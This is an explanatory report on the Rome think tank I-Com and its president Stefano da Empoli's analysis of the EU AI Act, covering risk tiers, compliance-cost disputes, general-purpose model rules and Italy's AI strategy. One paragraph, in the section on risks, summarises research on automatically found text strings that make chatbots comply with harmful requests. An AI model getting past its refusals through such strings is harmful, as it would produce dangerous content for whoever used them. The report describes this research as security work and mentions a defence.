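# I-Com and Stefano da Empoli on the EU AI Act

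## I-Com, Stefano da Empoli and the law they examined

The Institute for Competitiveness (I-Com) is a think tank in Rome and Brussels whose president is the economist Stefano da Empoli. It has followed the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, since 2021, when the European Commission proposed it. Its work up to the law's adoption in 2024 included two events and two papers. I-Com's *Towards a European Leadership on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) was an online talk on 27 September 2021 with Brando Benifei, a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) who was steering the law through one of the Parliament's committees. I-Com's *Fine-Tuning the AI Act* (2023), a policy brief of 24 February 2023, dealt with the law's definitions, its high-risk category and the checks that products in that category must pass. On 12 December 2023, four days after the EU institutions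 reached a political deal, I-Com held a roundtable on the law's impact in Italy. Studio Legale Finocchiaro, the law firm of one speaker, announced the event in *Intelligenza Artificiale, verso la Strategia italiana* (2023). In March 2024, *Innovare con Intelligenza*, a long paper by da Empoli, Compagnucci and colleagues (2024), offered guidelines for responsible AI in the public and private sectors.

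### The institute and how it works

A group of scholars, professionals and managers founded I-Com in 2005 to promote debate and analysis on competitiveness, according to its *About us* page. It works on digitalisation, energy, innovation, health and institutions, so AI law is one subject among many. I-Com opened a Brussels office in 2016. It did so to hold events close to EU decision-makers, according to *Istituto per la Competitività*, its profile on the website of the Anna Lindh Foundation, a Euro-Mediterranean network.

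In July 2017 I-Com joined the Global Trade and Innovation Policy Alliance, a network of 25 think tanks from five continents. The alliance favours freer markets and trade, but also wants governments to actively support innovation and productivity. I-Com's *Mission* describes the alliance as avoiding both anti-global populism and liberalism that leaves governments no role. I-Com could therefore be expected to ask how the AI Act's rules would affect firms and investment, but there was no reason to expect it to reject regulation as such.

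I-Com publishes studies, short briefs and newspaper articles, runs conferences and training, and does consultancy. By its own count, it produced more than 400 publications and 300 events in roughly its first decade. Many of the events are small. The 2023 brief, for example, accompanied a breakfast meeting on 8 February 2023, where Benifei spoke alongside Lucilla Sioli of the Commission's digital department and Carlos Romero Duplà of Spain's representation to the EU. People from industry, trade and consumer associations, NGOs and the EU institutions attended. I-Com's *Fine-Tuning the AI Act* notes that the meeting ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets those present use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The brief is public, but there is no attributed public account of what the three guests thought of it.

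Joint publications also need careful attribution. I-Com belongs to PromethEUs, a network of four southern European think tanks that also includes the Elcano Royal Institute in Spain, IOBE in Greece and the Institute of Public Policy in Lisbon. The Lisbon institute wrote the long chapter on the AI Act in the network's joint paper, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Da Empoli and an I-Com colleague, Maria Rosaria Della Porta, wrote the chapter on generative AI.

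### Money and partners

Little public information is available about I-Com's funding. I-Com is a non-profit association funded by private memberships, sponsorships and consultancy work. Its Anna Lindh Foundation profile, undated but from 2017 or later, lists a yearly budget of 1.4 million euros. Each supporting member sits in the assembly that approves the budget and the annual plan of activities. I-Com also states that it may organise events and research "on its own initiative or upon request from partners".

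On 14 October 2020, six months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, I-Com's website named as partners the large technology companies Amazon, Google, Huawei and Qualcomm, the energy company Enel, the drug makers Johnson & Johnson and MSD, and the EU office of British American Tobacco. Tobacco Tactics, a tobacco industry watchdog, preserves the list on its page *Institute for Competitiveness (I-Com)*. The list is from a single day and does not establish who was paying in 2021 or 2023.

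I-Com's later links with companies are easier to date. According to the event page, I-Com's *The impact of AI on EU competitiveness, investments and sustainability* (2025), Microsoft's head of policy, Jeremy Rollison, gave the opening remarks at a July 2025 breakfast where da Empoli presented an I-Com study of AI in Italy. I-Com also worked with the software company TeamSystem on research into AI in Italian firms, which it publicised the same month (I-Com, 2025). Six telecoms companies, including Ericsson, WindTre and Unidata, were partners in the project behind a report on networks that appears in a January 2026 press review from Unidata (2026). None of these sources gives the amount any one company paid. The natural place to look for a dated figure is the EU Transparency Register, a public database where organisations that try to influence EU decisions state whose interests they represent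 and what resources they spend.

Several of these companies develop or sell AI, and a law that makes them test and document their products costs them money. If I-Com argues that the high-risk category is too wide, whether it is right still depends on the text of the law, whoever paid for the paper. Funding is more likely to affect the choice of subject, including which costs a study counts and which harms it leaves out. A loose precedent outside AI is I-Com's 2020 recommendation to make smokeless tobacco products more widely available as a way to reduce harm. In October of that year, I-Com's list of partners included a tobacco company, which was gone from the list by 3 November. Tobacco Tactics documents the overlap but does not show that the company influenced the recommendation. Likewise, funding from technology firms does not by itself show that they influenced I-Com's work on the AI Act.

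### Stefano da Empoli

Da Empoli founded I-Com and is its president and principal policy analyst. He teaches political economy and economic policy at Roma Tre University, and took master's degrees in economics in Piedmont and at George Mason University in Virginia. Much of his published work is about energy markets, infrastructure and the governance of institutions. He has also carried out studies and consultancy for the Italian Senate, the Italian government's department for EU policies and the OECD. I-Com's biography says he has held advisory posts on taskforces and scientific boards, but doesn't name the bodies.

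Da Empoli approaches AI as an economist. His books on the subject include one on Italy, published in 2019, and *L'economia di ChatGPT* ("The economics of ChatGPT"), published in 2023. I-Com's *Publications* includes the latter's January 2024 presentation. Silvia Compagnucci, I-Com's vice president and a co-author of the March 2024 paper, has contributed to the legal side of its digital work. She is a lawyer who has worked in the legal service of Italy's communications regulator and in the regulatory department of the energy company E.ON.

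### How the Act sorts uses of AI

The law that I-Com and da Empoli examined grew out of a Commission white paper of February 2020, which aimed to spread the use of AI and to deal with its risks. The Commission's proposal of April 2021, *Regole armonizzate sull'intelligenza artificiale (legge sull'intelligenza artificiale)*, took up the second aim. In it, the Commission undertook to impose only the minimum requirements needed, without unduly hindering technical development or disproportionately raising the cost of bringing AI to market. That was an obvious standard for I-Com, an institute concerned with competitiveness, to apply to the text.

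The Commission kept the promise through a risk-based approach, under which duties depend on the risk of a particular use. The Commission's current guide to the law, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk.

The top tier now covers nine uses that the Act prohibits, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, was added later and takes effect in December 2026.

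The Act allows the next category, high-risk AI systems, on the EU market only if they meet set requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery, or because people use it for tasks such as scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan or sorting job applications.

The main duty for limited-risk systems is transparency. A chatbot must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, and the 2021 proposal already included a similar duty for deepfakes. All other systems are minimal-risk, and the law firm CMS gives spam filters and video games as examples. The Act creates no specific duties for these systems, though it invites companies to sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

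General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, fit this scheme badly because one model can have many uses. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for them, and negotiators later added a separate set of duties.

### A CV-screening tool under the Act

Suppose that a software company in Milan develops a program that reads CVs and ranks the applicants, and that a supermarket chain buys it to hire cashiers. In the Act's terms the software company is the provider, which develops the system or places it on the market. The chain is the deployer, which uses it in its own work. (The 2021 proposal called deployers "users".)

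The provider first classifies its product. CV-sorting software for recruitment is on the Commission's list of high-risk uses. The Commission's reason is that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard for a rejected applicant to show unfair treatment. The technique alone does not determine the risk level, since much the same text-sorting method would be minimal risk if it sorted junk mail.

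Nearly all the requirements fall on the provider. According to the consultancy EY (2024), they include systems for managing risk and quality, rules for handling data, human oversight, cybersecurity and technical documentation. The Milan company, for instance, must check whether the past hiring decisions in its training data would teach the program to mark down women or older applicants. The Commission's proposal linked the rules on data quality and testing to this danger of algorithmic discrimination. The company must also design the program so that a recruiter can understand a ranking and overrule it, and keep records that let an authority see how the program works.

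Before first selling a recruitment tool, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the requirements for high-risk systems. An outside body assesses some high-risk systems, but Article 43 of the Act has providers of recruitment tools assess their own and document the result. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, can make this easier because the law presumes that a provider who follows them meets the requirements they cover. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and may sell the tool, but must monitor how it performs once customers are using it.

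The supermarket chain has fewer obligations. It must use the tool according to the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee it, and tell applicants that an AI system is helping to make decisions about them. Luxinnovation (2025), a briefing from Luxembourg's innovation agency, adds that deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment "where applicable". The Act requires this mainly of public bodies and of private firms that provide public services, so the supermarket would probably be exempt, but a city council using the same software would have to do the assessment.

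The example also shows why I-Com chose definitions, high-risk uses and conformity assessments as the subject of its 2023 brief. A provider just inside the high-risk line must do all of the work above, while one just outside it has almost none to do, so where that line falls may matter more to a small company than the content of any single requirement. The Milan company also has longer to prepare than lawmakers first intended, because the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026.

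### From proposal to law

The European Parliament (2024) traces the first formal call for an EU framework on AI to its own 2017 recommendations on robotics. The law took a little over three years from proposal to entry into force. I-Com's 2021 talk and 2023 brief came while the wording was still open to change, with the brief appearing after the Council adopted its position and before the Parliament adopted its own. By the December 2023 roundtable, negotiators had reached the main compromises.

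- **21 April 2021, proposal.** The Commission published its draft.
- **December 2022, Council position.** The Council, in which the governments of the member states sit, adopted its common position, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Europe's AI Act Moves Forward* (2023) reported.
- **June 2023, Parliament position.** MEPs passed their own version by what Arnold & Porter's *Three's Company* (2023) called an overwhelming majority.
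- **8 December 2023, trilogue agreement.** Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settled the main points after a session of 36 hours, by the account of the European University Institute in EUI's *Innovate or regulate* (2024).
- **March to May 2024, adoption.** The Parliament approved the text on 13 March with 523 votes in favour, a figure that Rodriguez Martinez and Carnevali (2024), in *Meet the Europeans behind the world's first AI regulation*, report. The Council gave its approval on 21 May.
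- **1 August 2024, entry into force.** This followed publication in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July, the date that Ferri and Villani (2026) cite.

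## The 2021 proposal and I-Com's first criticisms

Five months after the Commission published its draft, I-Com invited Brando Benifei, the draft's rapporteur (lead MEP) in the Parliament's committee on the internal market and consumer protection, to an online talk on how to balance innovation and fundamental rights. Da Empoli opened the talk on 27 September 2021, and Benifei gave the keynote and the closing remarks. I-Com's account includes the questions that participants discussed but none of Benifei's answers.

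I-Com asked what technical and regulatory obstacles still held back AI in Europe. It asked whether EU law was enough to deal with problems such as security, privacy and discrimination and, if not, where the gaps were. It also asked whether the EU could compete in the global AI race and how the new law might help. Finally, it asked how much compliance would cost companies and how to keep those costs down while still achieving trustworthy AI.

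These were prompts for discussion rather than positions. I-Com came closest to taking a position when it emphasized "proportionate and flexible rules" that would also set the highest standard in the world. Those aims can conflict, since a more demanding standard usually costs more to meet.

### The dispute over the cost of the law

The Center for Data Innovation had already published an estimate of the costs in July 2021, written by its policy analyst Benjamin Mueller. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which the news site Tech Monitor describes as a pro-industry US think tank. In the press release for the report, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller said the law would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. A small business with one high-risk product would pay up to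 €400,000, or about 40% of its profits. The full report, ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), left out costs that Mueller thought real but could not quantify, such as entrepreneurs moving abroad.

Mueller drew on a study that the Commission had ordered. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) put the cost of meeting the requirements at roughly 17% of investment in AI. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, published a rebuttal to Mueller, *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), three days before I-Com's talk. CEPS inferred that he had multiplied the 17% by all the money that Europe might invest in AI between 2021 and 2025.

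CEPS objected that the main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which its study assumed to be 10% of the total (the Commission expected 5% to 15%). CEPS added that the full 17% applies only to a firm that does none of the required work already. Most firms check that a product is accurate before they sell it, even when no law requires it.

The Commission made much the same case to Tech Monitor. Mueller replied that the 10% was arbitrary, because the sectors covered by the high-risk label made up as much as 35% of the European economy. An EU official answered that the law would not treat every application in those sectors as high-risk. Mueller also argued that if firms already did the work, there was less need for a law. The Commission answered that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' goodwill.

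CEPS was right about the Center's €31 billion figure. The yearly estimates by Renda and colleagues for the EU from 2021 to 2025 add up to about €2.4 billion for compliance, or €4.4 billion with conformity assessments. Replacing their 10% with Mueller's 35% would raise these totals to roughly €8.5 billion and €15.5 billion, at most half the Center's figure.

Still, nobody could know the true share of high-risk systems while the text could still change. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller himself said that the argument depended on this share. CEPS accepted that researchers could reasonably challenge its 10% figure.

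### A firm with and without a quality management system

The €400,000 figure for a small business is harder to dismiss. Most of it pays for a quality management system, the internal procedures a firm uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its products. The figures come from Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a firm with 100 employees bringing one medical device to market. Renda and colleagues presented these figures at a workshop, where six of the eleven respondents judged them the most realistic.

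In its reply, CEPS gave €193,000 to €330,000 as the cost of setting up a new system, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. It stressed that a firm pays all of this only if it has no system to begin with. The study itself also has figures for a firm that does have one, and for smaller firms:

| Cost of one high-risk product | No quality system | Quality system in place |
|---|---|---|
| One-off costs, 100 staff | €193,000–330,050 | €117,750–174,800 |
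| Yearly costs, 100 staff | €71,400 | €71,400 |
| First-year total, 100 staff | €264,400–401,450 | €189,150–246,200 |
| First-year total, 50 staff | €216,000–319,000 | €159,000–202,000 |

CEPS suggested that the Center had simply added the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance. It probably had, but Renda and colleagues added the same costs and got €401,450. The Center's mistake was to apply the figure to a business with up to 50 employees, for which the study's maximum was €319,000. If profits were as the Center assumed, that would still take about a third of them in the first year.

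The Commission's defence also conflicted with its own supporting study. An official told Tech Monitor that most of these companies already had quality systems and so would face no additional costs. The study estimated that such a firm would still pay at least €117,750 up front, mostly for outside audits and an information security management system. The yearly figure for this firm does look too high, though, because it includes €62,400 for an employee to run the quality system. Renda and colleagues elsewhere treat that as a normal business cost for a firm that already has one.

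All of these estimates assume an outside body audits the firm. The Milan company with the CV-screening tool would assess its own product, so it could avoid those fees. Without the audits and outside review, the study's one-off costs come to about €125,000 to €225,000 for a 100-person firm with no quality system, and €50,000 to €70,000 for one with such a system.

Renda and colleagues also excluded outside legal advice from their study, though they found rates of €250 to €1,600 an hour, and did not estimate the sales a firm loses while it waits for certification. They warned that the upfront cost could keep small firms out of the market. Mueller drew the same conclusion, so the two sides were closer on this point than their exchange suggests.

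I-Com did not take part in the dispute. In its account of the talk and its summary of the 2023 brief, it gave no cost estimate and did not endorse the Center's figures or CEPS's.

Lawmakers later made some allowance for small firms. Under the Act as amended in July 2026, a provider's quality system must be proportionate to its size, and smaller companies may use a simplified form for technical documentation (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In the amendment's preamble, the Council of the EU and the Parliament acknowledged a compliance burden "heavier than expected". They blamed late standards and late preparations by national authorities, a different problem from the one CEPS and the Center had argued about.

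### The 2023 brief: unclear terms

By February 2023 I-Com had set out specific complaints in *Fine-Tuning the AI Act*, the brief for its breakfast with Benifei, Sioli and Romero Duplà. I-Com did not oppose the law, and expected it to help confirm Europe as a global standard setter, as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, had done.

I-Com's public summary of the brief identifies problems but does not propose new wording. Readers can therefore check whether lawmakers dealt with each problem, but not whether they did so in the way I-Com wanted. There is also no evidence that lawmakers acted because of the brief.

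I-Com first wanted clarification of "subliminal technique", a term in the ban on manipulative AI, and of the phrase "in a view to". An EU regulation is meant to apply in the same way everywhere, but national authorities do most of the enforcing. If the authorities in Rome and Madrid read a vague term differently, I-Com argued, the attempt at harmonisation could be in vain. Two regulators could easily agree about an image that flashes past too quickly to notice, but they could well disagree about a shopping app that times its offers for moments when a user is tired.

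Lawmakers broadened the ban, and the final version covers "subliminal, purposefully manipulative, or deceptive techniques", as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The exact limits of "subliminal" therefore matter less, because the ban may cover the shopping app as manipulative instead. The ban also applies to techniques with a harmful "objective or effect", so a provider cannot avoid it merely by denying intent. If I-Com's doubt about "in a view to" concerned intent, this wording would settle it.

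A fuller explanation came only with the Commission's guidelines of 4 February 2025, two days after the ban took effect. According to the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados (2025), the guidelines explain terms that the Act does not define, including subliminal techniques, such as visual subliminal messages. The guidelines also break each ban into conditions that must all be met for it to apply, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

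This addresses most of I-Com's complaint about clarity, but not all of its concern about diverging interpretations. The guidelines are non-binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* points out. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). Until the Court rules on a term, national authorities can still interpret it differently.

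Other critics objected to a more basic definition, that of AI itself. In *More Than Meets The AI*, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) argued that the draft's definition would cover a broad range of software. Under the adopted definition, an AI system must operate with some autonomy and infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Commission has issued guidelines on this definition too, but it is not among the examples in I-Com's summary.

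### Where to draw the high-risk line

I-Com also doubted that the draft put every use of AI in the right risk category, especially biometric identification, or recognising people by features such as their faces. The final law still divides this technology between two categories. The European Commission lists real-time remote identification by police in public places as prohibited, and remote biometric identification more generally as high-risk. I-Com evidently still had doubts on 4 December 2023, four days before the trilogue deal, when it published an article by Valentina Mauro on limiting the technology.

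For other high-risk uses, the adopted law has an exception that the 2021 draft lacked. A system on the list of sensitive uses can stay out of the high-risk category if it does not materially influence a decision. This spares some providers the full set of duties, but providers now have to work out whether the exception covers them.

The Commission owed them guidelines on this by 2 February 2026 and missed the date, as IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* recounts. The draft came out in May. In the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the examples are concrete enough to apply to the Milan company:

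- A program that scores or ranks applicants is high-risk, even if a recruiter makes the final choice.
- A tool that only reorganises the information in CVs may pass the filter, unless it profiles people.
- A clause in the contract that rules out high-risk uses does not help if the company's own marketing promotes them.

The July 2026 amendment also narrowed the conditions under which AI inside a regulated product counts as high-risk. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission uses lift doors in the draft guidelines as an example of a product whose malfunction could injure someone.

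I-Com's concern about classification has thus received a substantial but slow answer. More than three years after the brief, companies were still working from draft guidelines. The Commission has promised the final version by the end of 2026, according to the software vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

### Sandboxes and training

The remaining questions in I-Com's summary concerned regulatory sandboxes, training and general-purpose AI, for which lawmakers later wrote separate rules. I-Com raised the question of setting up both national and cross-border sandboxes.

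The adopted law deals with both. Each member state must set up at least one sandbox or take part in one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 58*, the Commission must write common rules "to avoid fragmentation", and taking part in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effects across the EU. Small firms can take part for free, apart from exceptional costs, and authorities must answer applications within three months.

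Only Spain had a working sandbox in August 2025, according to a count cited in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026). Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority used the experience to write guidance for other companies. The Commission published draft common rules in December 2025 but had not adopted them by April 2026, which left governments to design their own schemes. Marcelin warns that providers might then pick the least strict sandbox, which is close to the fragmentation that worried I-Com. The deadline for countries to set up a sandbox has moved from August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026).

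Finally, I-Com argued that both regulators and companies needed new skills. The Act makes providers and deployers responsible for their staff's AI literacy, meaning that staff should understand the systems they work with. The 2026 amendment softened this duty, so firms must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission and member states must help firms, especially small ones. For the supermarket chain, a short course for the recruiters who use the CV tool might well be enough. A national authority has a harder task, because its staff must be able to judge whether the tool itself complies with the law.

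## Generative AI, the final negotiations and adoption, 2023 to 2024

General-purpose AI was among the open questions in I-Com's February 2023 brief, and by the autumn it had become one of the hardest points in the negotiations. The 2021 proposal had no rules for models with many uses, and in November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such a model. In its June 2023 version of the law, the Parliament added duties for developers of "foundation models", large models that other companies adapt for their own products.

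### Self-regulation or binding rules

In November 2023, shortly before the final trilogue session, the governments of Italy, France and Germany favoured self-regulation for these models through a code of conduct and "model cards", documents in which a developer sets out a model's characteristics and limits. A contributor to an Italian forum thread, *AI Act accordo tra Italia, Francia e Germania*, understood their reasoning to be that the risk lies in the use of a model, not in the technology itself. This reasoning fits the risk-based approach. Italy's economy minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, objected more broadly that month, calling an approach concerned only with regulation, and not with innovation, short-sighted (MalpensaNews, 2023).

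Italian AI researchers answered on 26 November with an open letter to their government, the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi* (Giannotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023). Its signatories included Italy's main AI association and two prominent foreign computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They listed familiar weaknesses of generative models, such as undisclosed training data, bias and invented answers, but their main argument was economic. They argued that most of these models come from large companies outside Europe, and that without rules for those companies, small European firms that build on the models would carry the whole burden of complying with the Act while having no control over the part most likely to fail.

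For example, if the Milan company builds its CV-screening tool on an American language model, it must still check for bias, yet it cannot inspect the data the American company used. Giannotti and colleagues wanted "lean but certain" rules that would make the model's developer share the responsibility. They dismissed voluntary codes because nobody can punish a company for breaking one. They also said experience had shown such codes to be insufficient, but they gave no example.

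There is no readily available record of da Empoli's view of the three governments' plan, or of his reaction to the Parliament's and the Council's votes on the law in March and May 2024. His nearest statement dates from 27 October 2023, when I-Com presented its annual report on digital networks. In comments collected in I-Com's *Il digitale che vogliamo* (2023), he recalled that the EU's 2018 AI strategy had two pillars, investment and rules. He complained that the EU had moved decisively on rules while its investment had fallen behind the enormous sums spent in the United States. The report put American venture capital investment in AI at eleven times the EU's. Google, Qualcomm and several telecoms companies were partners in the project.

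Da Empoli objected to an imbalance that more investment could correct without changing the law. Five months later, he and colleagues described companies' voluntary commitments as a complement to regulation, and argued that regulation could work only if the private sector was involved. Neither statement shows whether he would have accepted a code of conduct in place of binding rules in November 2023.

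### The rules for general-purpose models

The negotiators chose binding rules, with a role for codes. The adopted Act sets requirements for general-purpose models and adds further ones for the most powerful (Consiglio regionale dell'Umbria, 2025). Under Article 53, a developer must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

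Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). A common rule of thumb for estimating this total is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, then multiply the result by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling both numbers would raise the total to 2.4 × 10^25, which is above it.

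Developers can use a code of practice to show they comply, so part of the three governments' idea survived. But a developer that refuses to sign the code must still meet the legal duties and can be fined for breaking them. The researchers got most of what they had asked for. The Milan company is entitled to information about the model's capabilities and limits, but it still has no right to inspect the training data.

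### Da Empoli's book on ChatGPT

Da Empoli set out his wider view of the technology in *L'economia di ChatGPT*, whose subtitle translates as "Between false fears and real risks". He began with the split between people who fear AI and people who praise it beyond reason. According to Bocconi University's *AI?*, he proposed instead to measure benefits and risks across the technology's possible applications and over the coming decades. The Italian version of the notice, *L'AI?*, adds that small Italian firms might gain from generative AI because of their particular characteristics.

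For the October 2023 report, I-Com and the company ByTek counted Google searches about AI in five countries. Italians made 33,950 such searches per 100,000 inhabitants in the first half of 2023, but I-Com counted only 17 per 100,000 that expressed fear. About a third of those concerned losing a job. These counts are a weak measure of how worried people were, because they depend on which search terms the analysts classed as fearful, and a worried person may well type a neutral question.

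On 24 January 2024, before the Parliament and the Council had voted on the law, da Empoli presented the book in Brussels with Benifei, Sioli and Alberto La Bella, who coordinated telecoms and transport at Italy's representation to the EU. I-Com published a summary of the book's argument but not of what the guests said. In the book, da Empoli argues that generative AI gives the United States a clear advantage over China, while Europe lags behind even though many of the scientists involved come from there. He also repeats his complaint that Italy has no real AI strategy.

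### The Italian strategy

In October 2023 da Empoli argued that a plan needs an adequate time horizon, its own budget, and a body to direct and monitor the work before it can be called a strategy. The Draghi government had approved Italy's AI programme for 2022–2024 in November 2021, with six objectives, eleven priority sectors and 24 policies. Da Empoli and colleagues considered three years too short and the programme too focused on research, and found that it had no dedicated budget or governance.

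I-Com returned to the subject at its roundtable on 12 December 2023. Studio Legale Finocchiaro announced two questions for the evening: what Italy's strategy was and how the AI Act would affect the country. There is no published account of the answers.

The government was already preparing a new plan. By March 2024 it had announced a public-private venture capital fund under the state investment bank CDP, and a foundation for AI in industry with €20 million a year. Its strategy for 2024–2026, published in July 2024, covered research, public administration, business and training, and proposed a foundation to carry out and monitor the measures. The strategy met da Empoli's objections on scope and, at least on paper, on governance. However, it again ran for three years and gave no overall budget.

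Law 132/2025 later filled some of the gap. It has been in force since 10 October 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025). The law allows up to €1 billion of investment in companies working on AI, cybersecurity and related technologies, but this money does not pay for training or for AI in public offices. It also requires the government to renew the strategy at least every two years.

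### Europe, the United States and China

I-Com's longest treatment of the law is the March 2024 paper *Innovare con Intelligenza*. Da Empoli and colleagues place the Act between two other models. China was among the first countries to regulate AI, with separate rules on recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media (January 2023) and generative AI (August 2023). Companies must label synthetic content, and those whose services can sway public opinion must register their algorithms with the state. Generative AI services must also respect "core socialist values". The I-Com team call this approach very invasive.

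The United States had relied on voluntary promises. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and eight more followed in September. The team compared earlier American guidelines to a mere appetiser before the AI Act, but saw President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as the start of a change. The order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

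This comparison of legal styles does not show how rules affect investment. By the paper's own figures, the United States had 35% of the world AI market in 2024 and China 13%, with Germany next at 4%. China ranked second even though it had regulated early and intrusively, so rules alone do not explain Europe's weaker position. Da Empoli's point about investment is one possible explanation.

Da Empoli and colleagues called the Act an extraordinarily important initiative. They expected a single regulation to bring legal certainty, let AI develop evenly across the EU and protect fundamental rights. They also recognised that technology can develop faster than the law, citing generative AI, which was absent from the 2021 proposal.

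Others in Italy doubted the promise of certainty. A few weeks earlier, in *Il nuovo regolamento europeo sull'IA*, Capacci, Galli and colleagues (2024) had agreed that AI needed some regulation but described the text as long, tortuous and extremely hard to interpret. They thought it looked more like a law delegating decisions to others than a regulation. The Commission's delay in issuing guidelines on high-risk systems supports their view, since companies could not be sure from the text alone how to classify some products. I-Com may still be right once guidelines, standards and court rulings have accumulated.

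### The bans and live facial recognition

The paper's legal analysis is based on a draft that circulated in late January 2024. It lists the prohibited practices, including social scoring and predicting crime based on someone's personality or family situation, and notes some limits to the prohibitions. For instance, police may still use software that looks for suspicious transactions or drug routes, as long as it does not profile individuals.

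Live facial recognition gets the most space. Da Empoli and colleagues explain the ban by the technology's potential for discrimination, and set out three exceptions for the police:

- searching for victims of crime and missing persons;
- responding to a threat to life or physical safety, or to a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in 16 listed crimes, including murder, drug trafficking and armed robbery.

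Suppose police in Rome want to scan the faces of passengers at a railway station to find an abducted child. Italy must first have a law that allows such searches, because the Act leaves each country free to permit them in full, in part or not at all. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an urgent case they can start first and request approval within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete the data. They could not scan faces to find a pickpocket, because theft is not on the Act's list of crimes that justify such a search.

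The adopted law differs from the paper's account in several places:

| Subject | March 2024 paper | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Live search for victims | Victims of crime | Victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation |
| Live search for suspects | 16 listed crimes | Same list, if the maximum sentence is at least four years |
| Facial recognition on recorded footage | Same rules as live use, with 48 hours for urgent approval | High-risk, with separate rules and a 48-hour limit |
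| Detecting financial fraud | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| Threshold for the most powerful models | 10^25 operations per second | 10^25 operations in total during training |
| European AI Board | National supervisors and the EU's data protection supervisor, with the Commission in the chair | One representative per country, one of whom takes the chair |
| Start of application | 24 months after entry into force | 6 months for bans, 12 for general-purpose models, 24 for most other rules |

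Later editing does not explain all of these differences. The description of the Board, for example, matches the Commission's 2021 proposal. The error in the threshold comes from confusing a speed with a total. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations a second would need about 116 days to perform 10^25. The error on fraud could matter most in practice, since a bank relying on the paper might have prepared for duties it did not have. The paper is reliable on most of the high-risk rules, including those on the risk management system, the automatic logs, the means of stopping a system safely and the exception for narrow or preparatory tasks.

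### Which risks I-Com took seriously

In the chapter on challenges, da Empoli and colleagues sort the risks by how hard they are to manage. They treat invented facts and deepfakes as serious because both can look convincing. A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices in May 2023, and a speculator could profit from a similar fake. They find it somewhat reassuring that AI also helps to detect such fakes.

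They describe a security experiment by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but the researchers wrote a program that searches for a string of text that makes a model more likely to begin by agreeing when it is added to such a request. Strings found on one model often worked on others, including commercial ones. A possible defence is to attack a model this way during training and teach it the right response.

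They thought privacy problems were solvable. Italy's data protection authority restricted OpenAI's use of Italians' data in March 2023, and ChatGPT went offline in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after letting people keep their conversations out of training. OpenAI also offered to delete false information about people because it could not correct the information.

Copyright seemed harder to them because existing law did not make clear whether developers must pay for the works they train on. The copyright policy and training summary that the Act requires help authors find out about this use, but do not settle whether developers must pay for it.

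The team was more hopeful than many about jobs. They suggested that generative AI could be the first form of automation to reduce inequality, because it imitates more advanced skills than earlier machines did. They said the outcome would depend on whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive, and therefore on training.

### The recommendations

I-Com's recommendations in the paper are almost all for the Italian government, and none would change the AI Act. The most detailed is a voucher that small firms could use to pay for a technology audit by an accredited body. The auditor would compare the firm with the best in its sector and suggest what to buy and whom to train. Da Empoli and his colleagues argued that years of tax credits had paid for equipment and software without first helping owners find out what they needed. The audits would also create demand for Italian innovation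 consultants.

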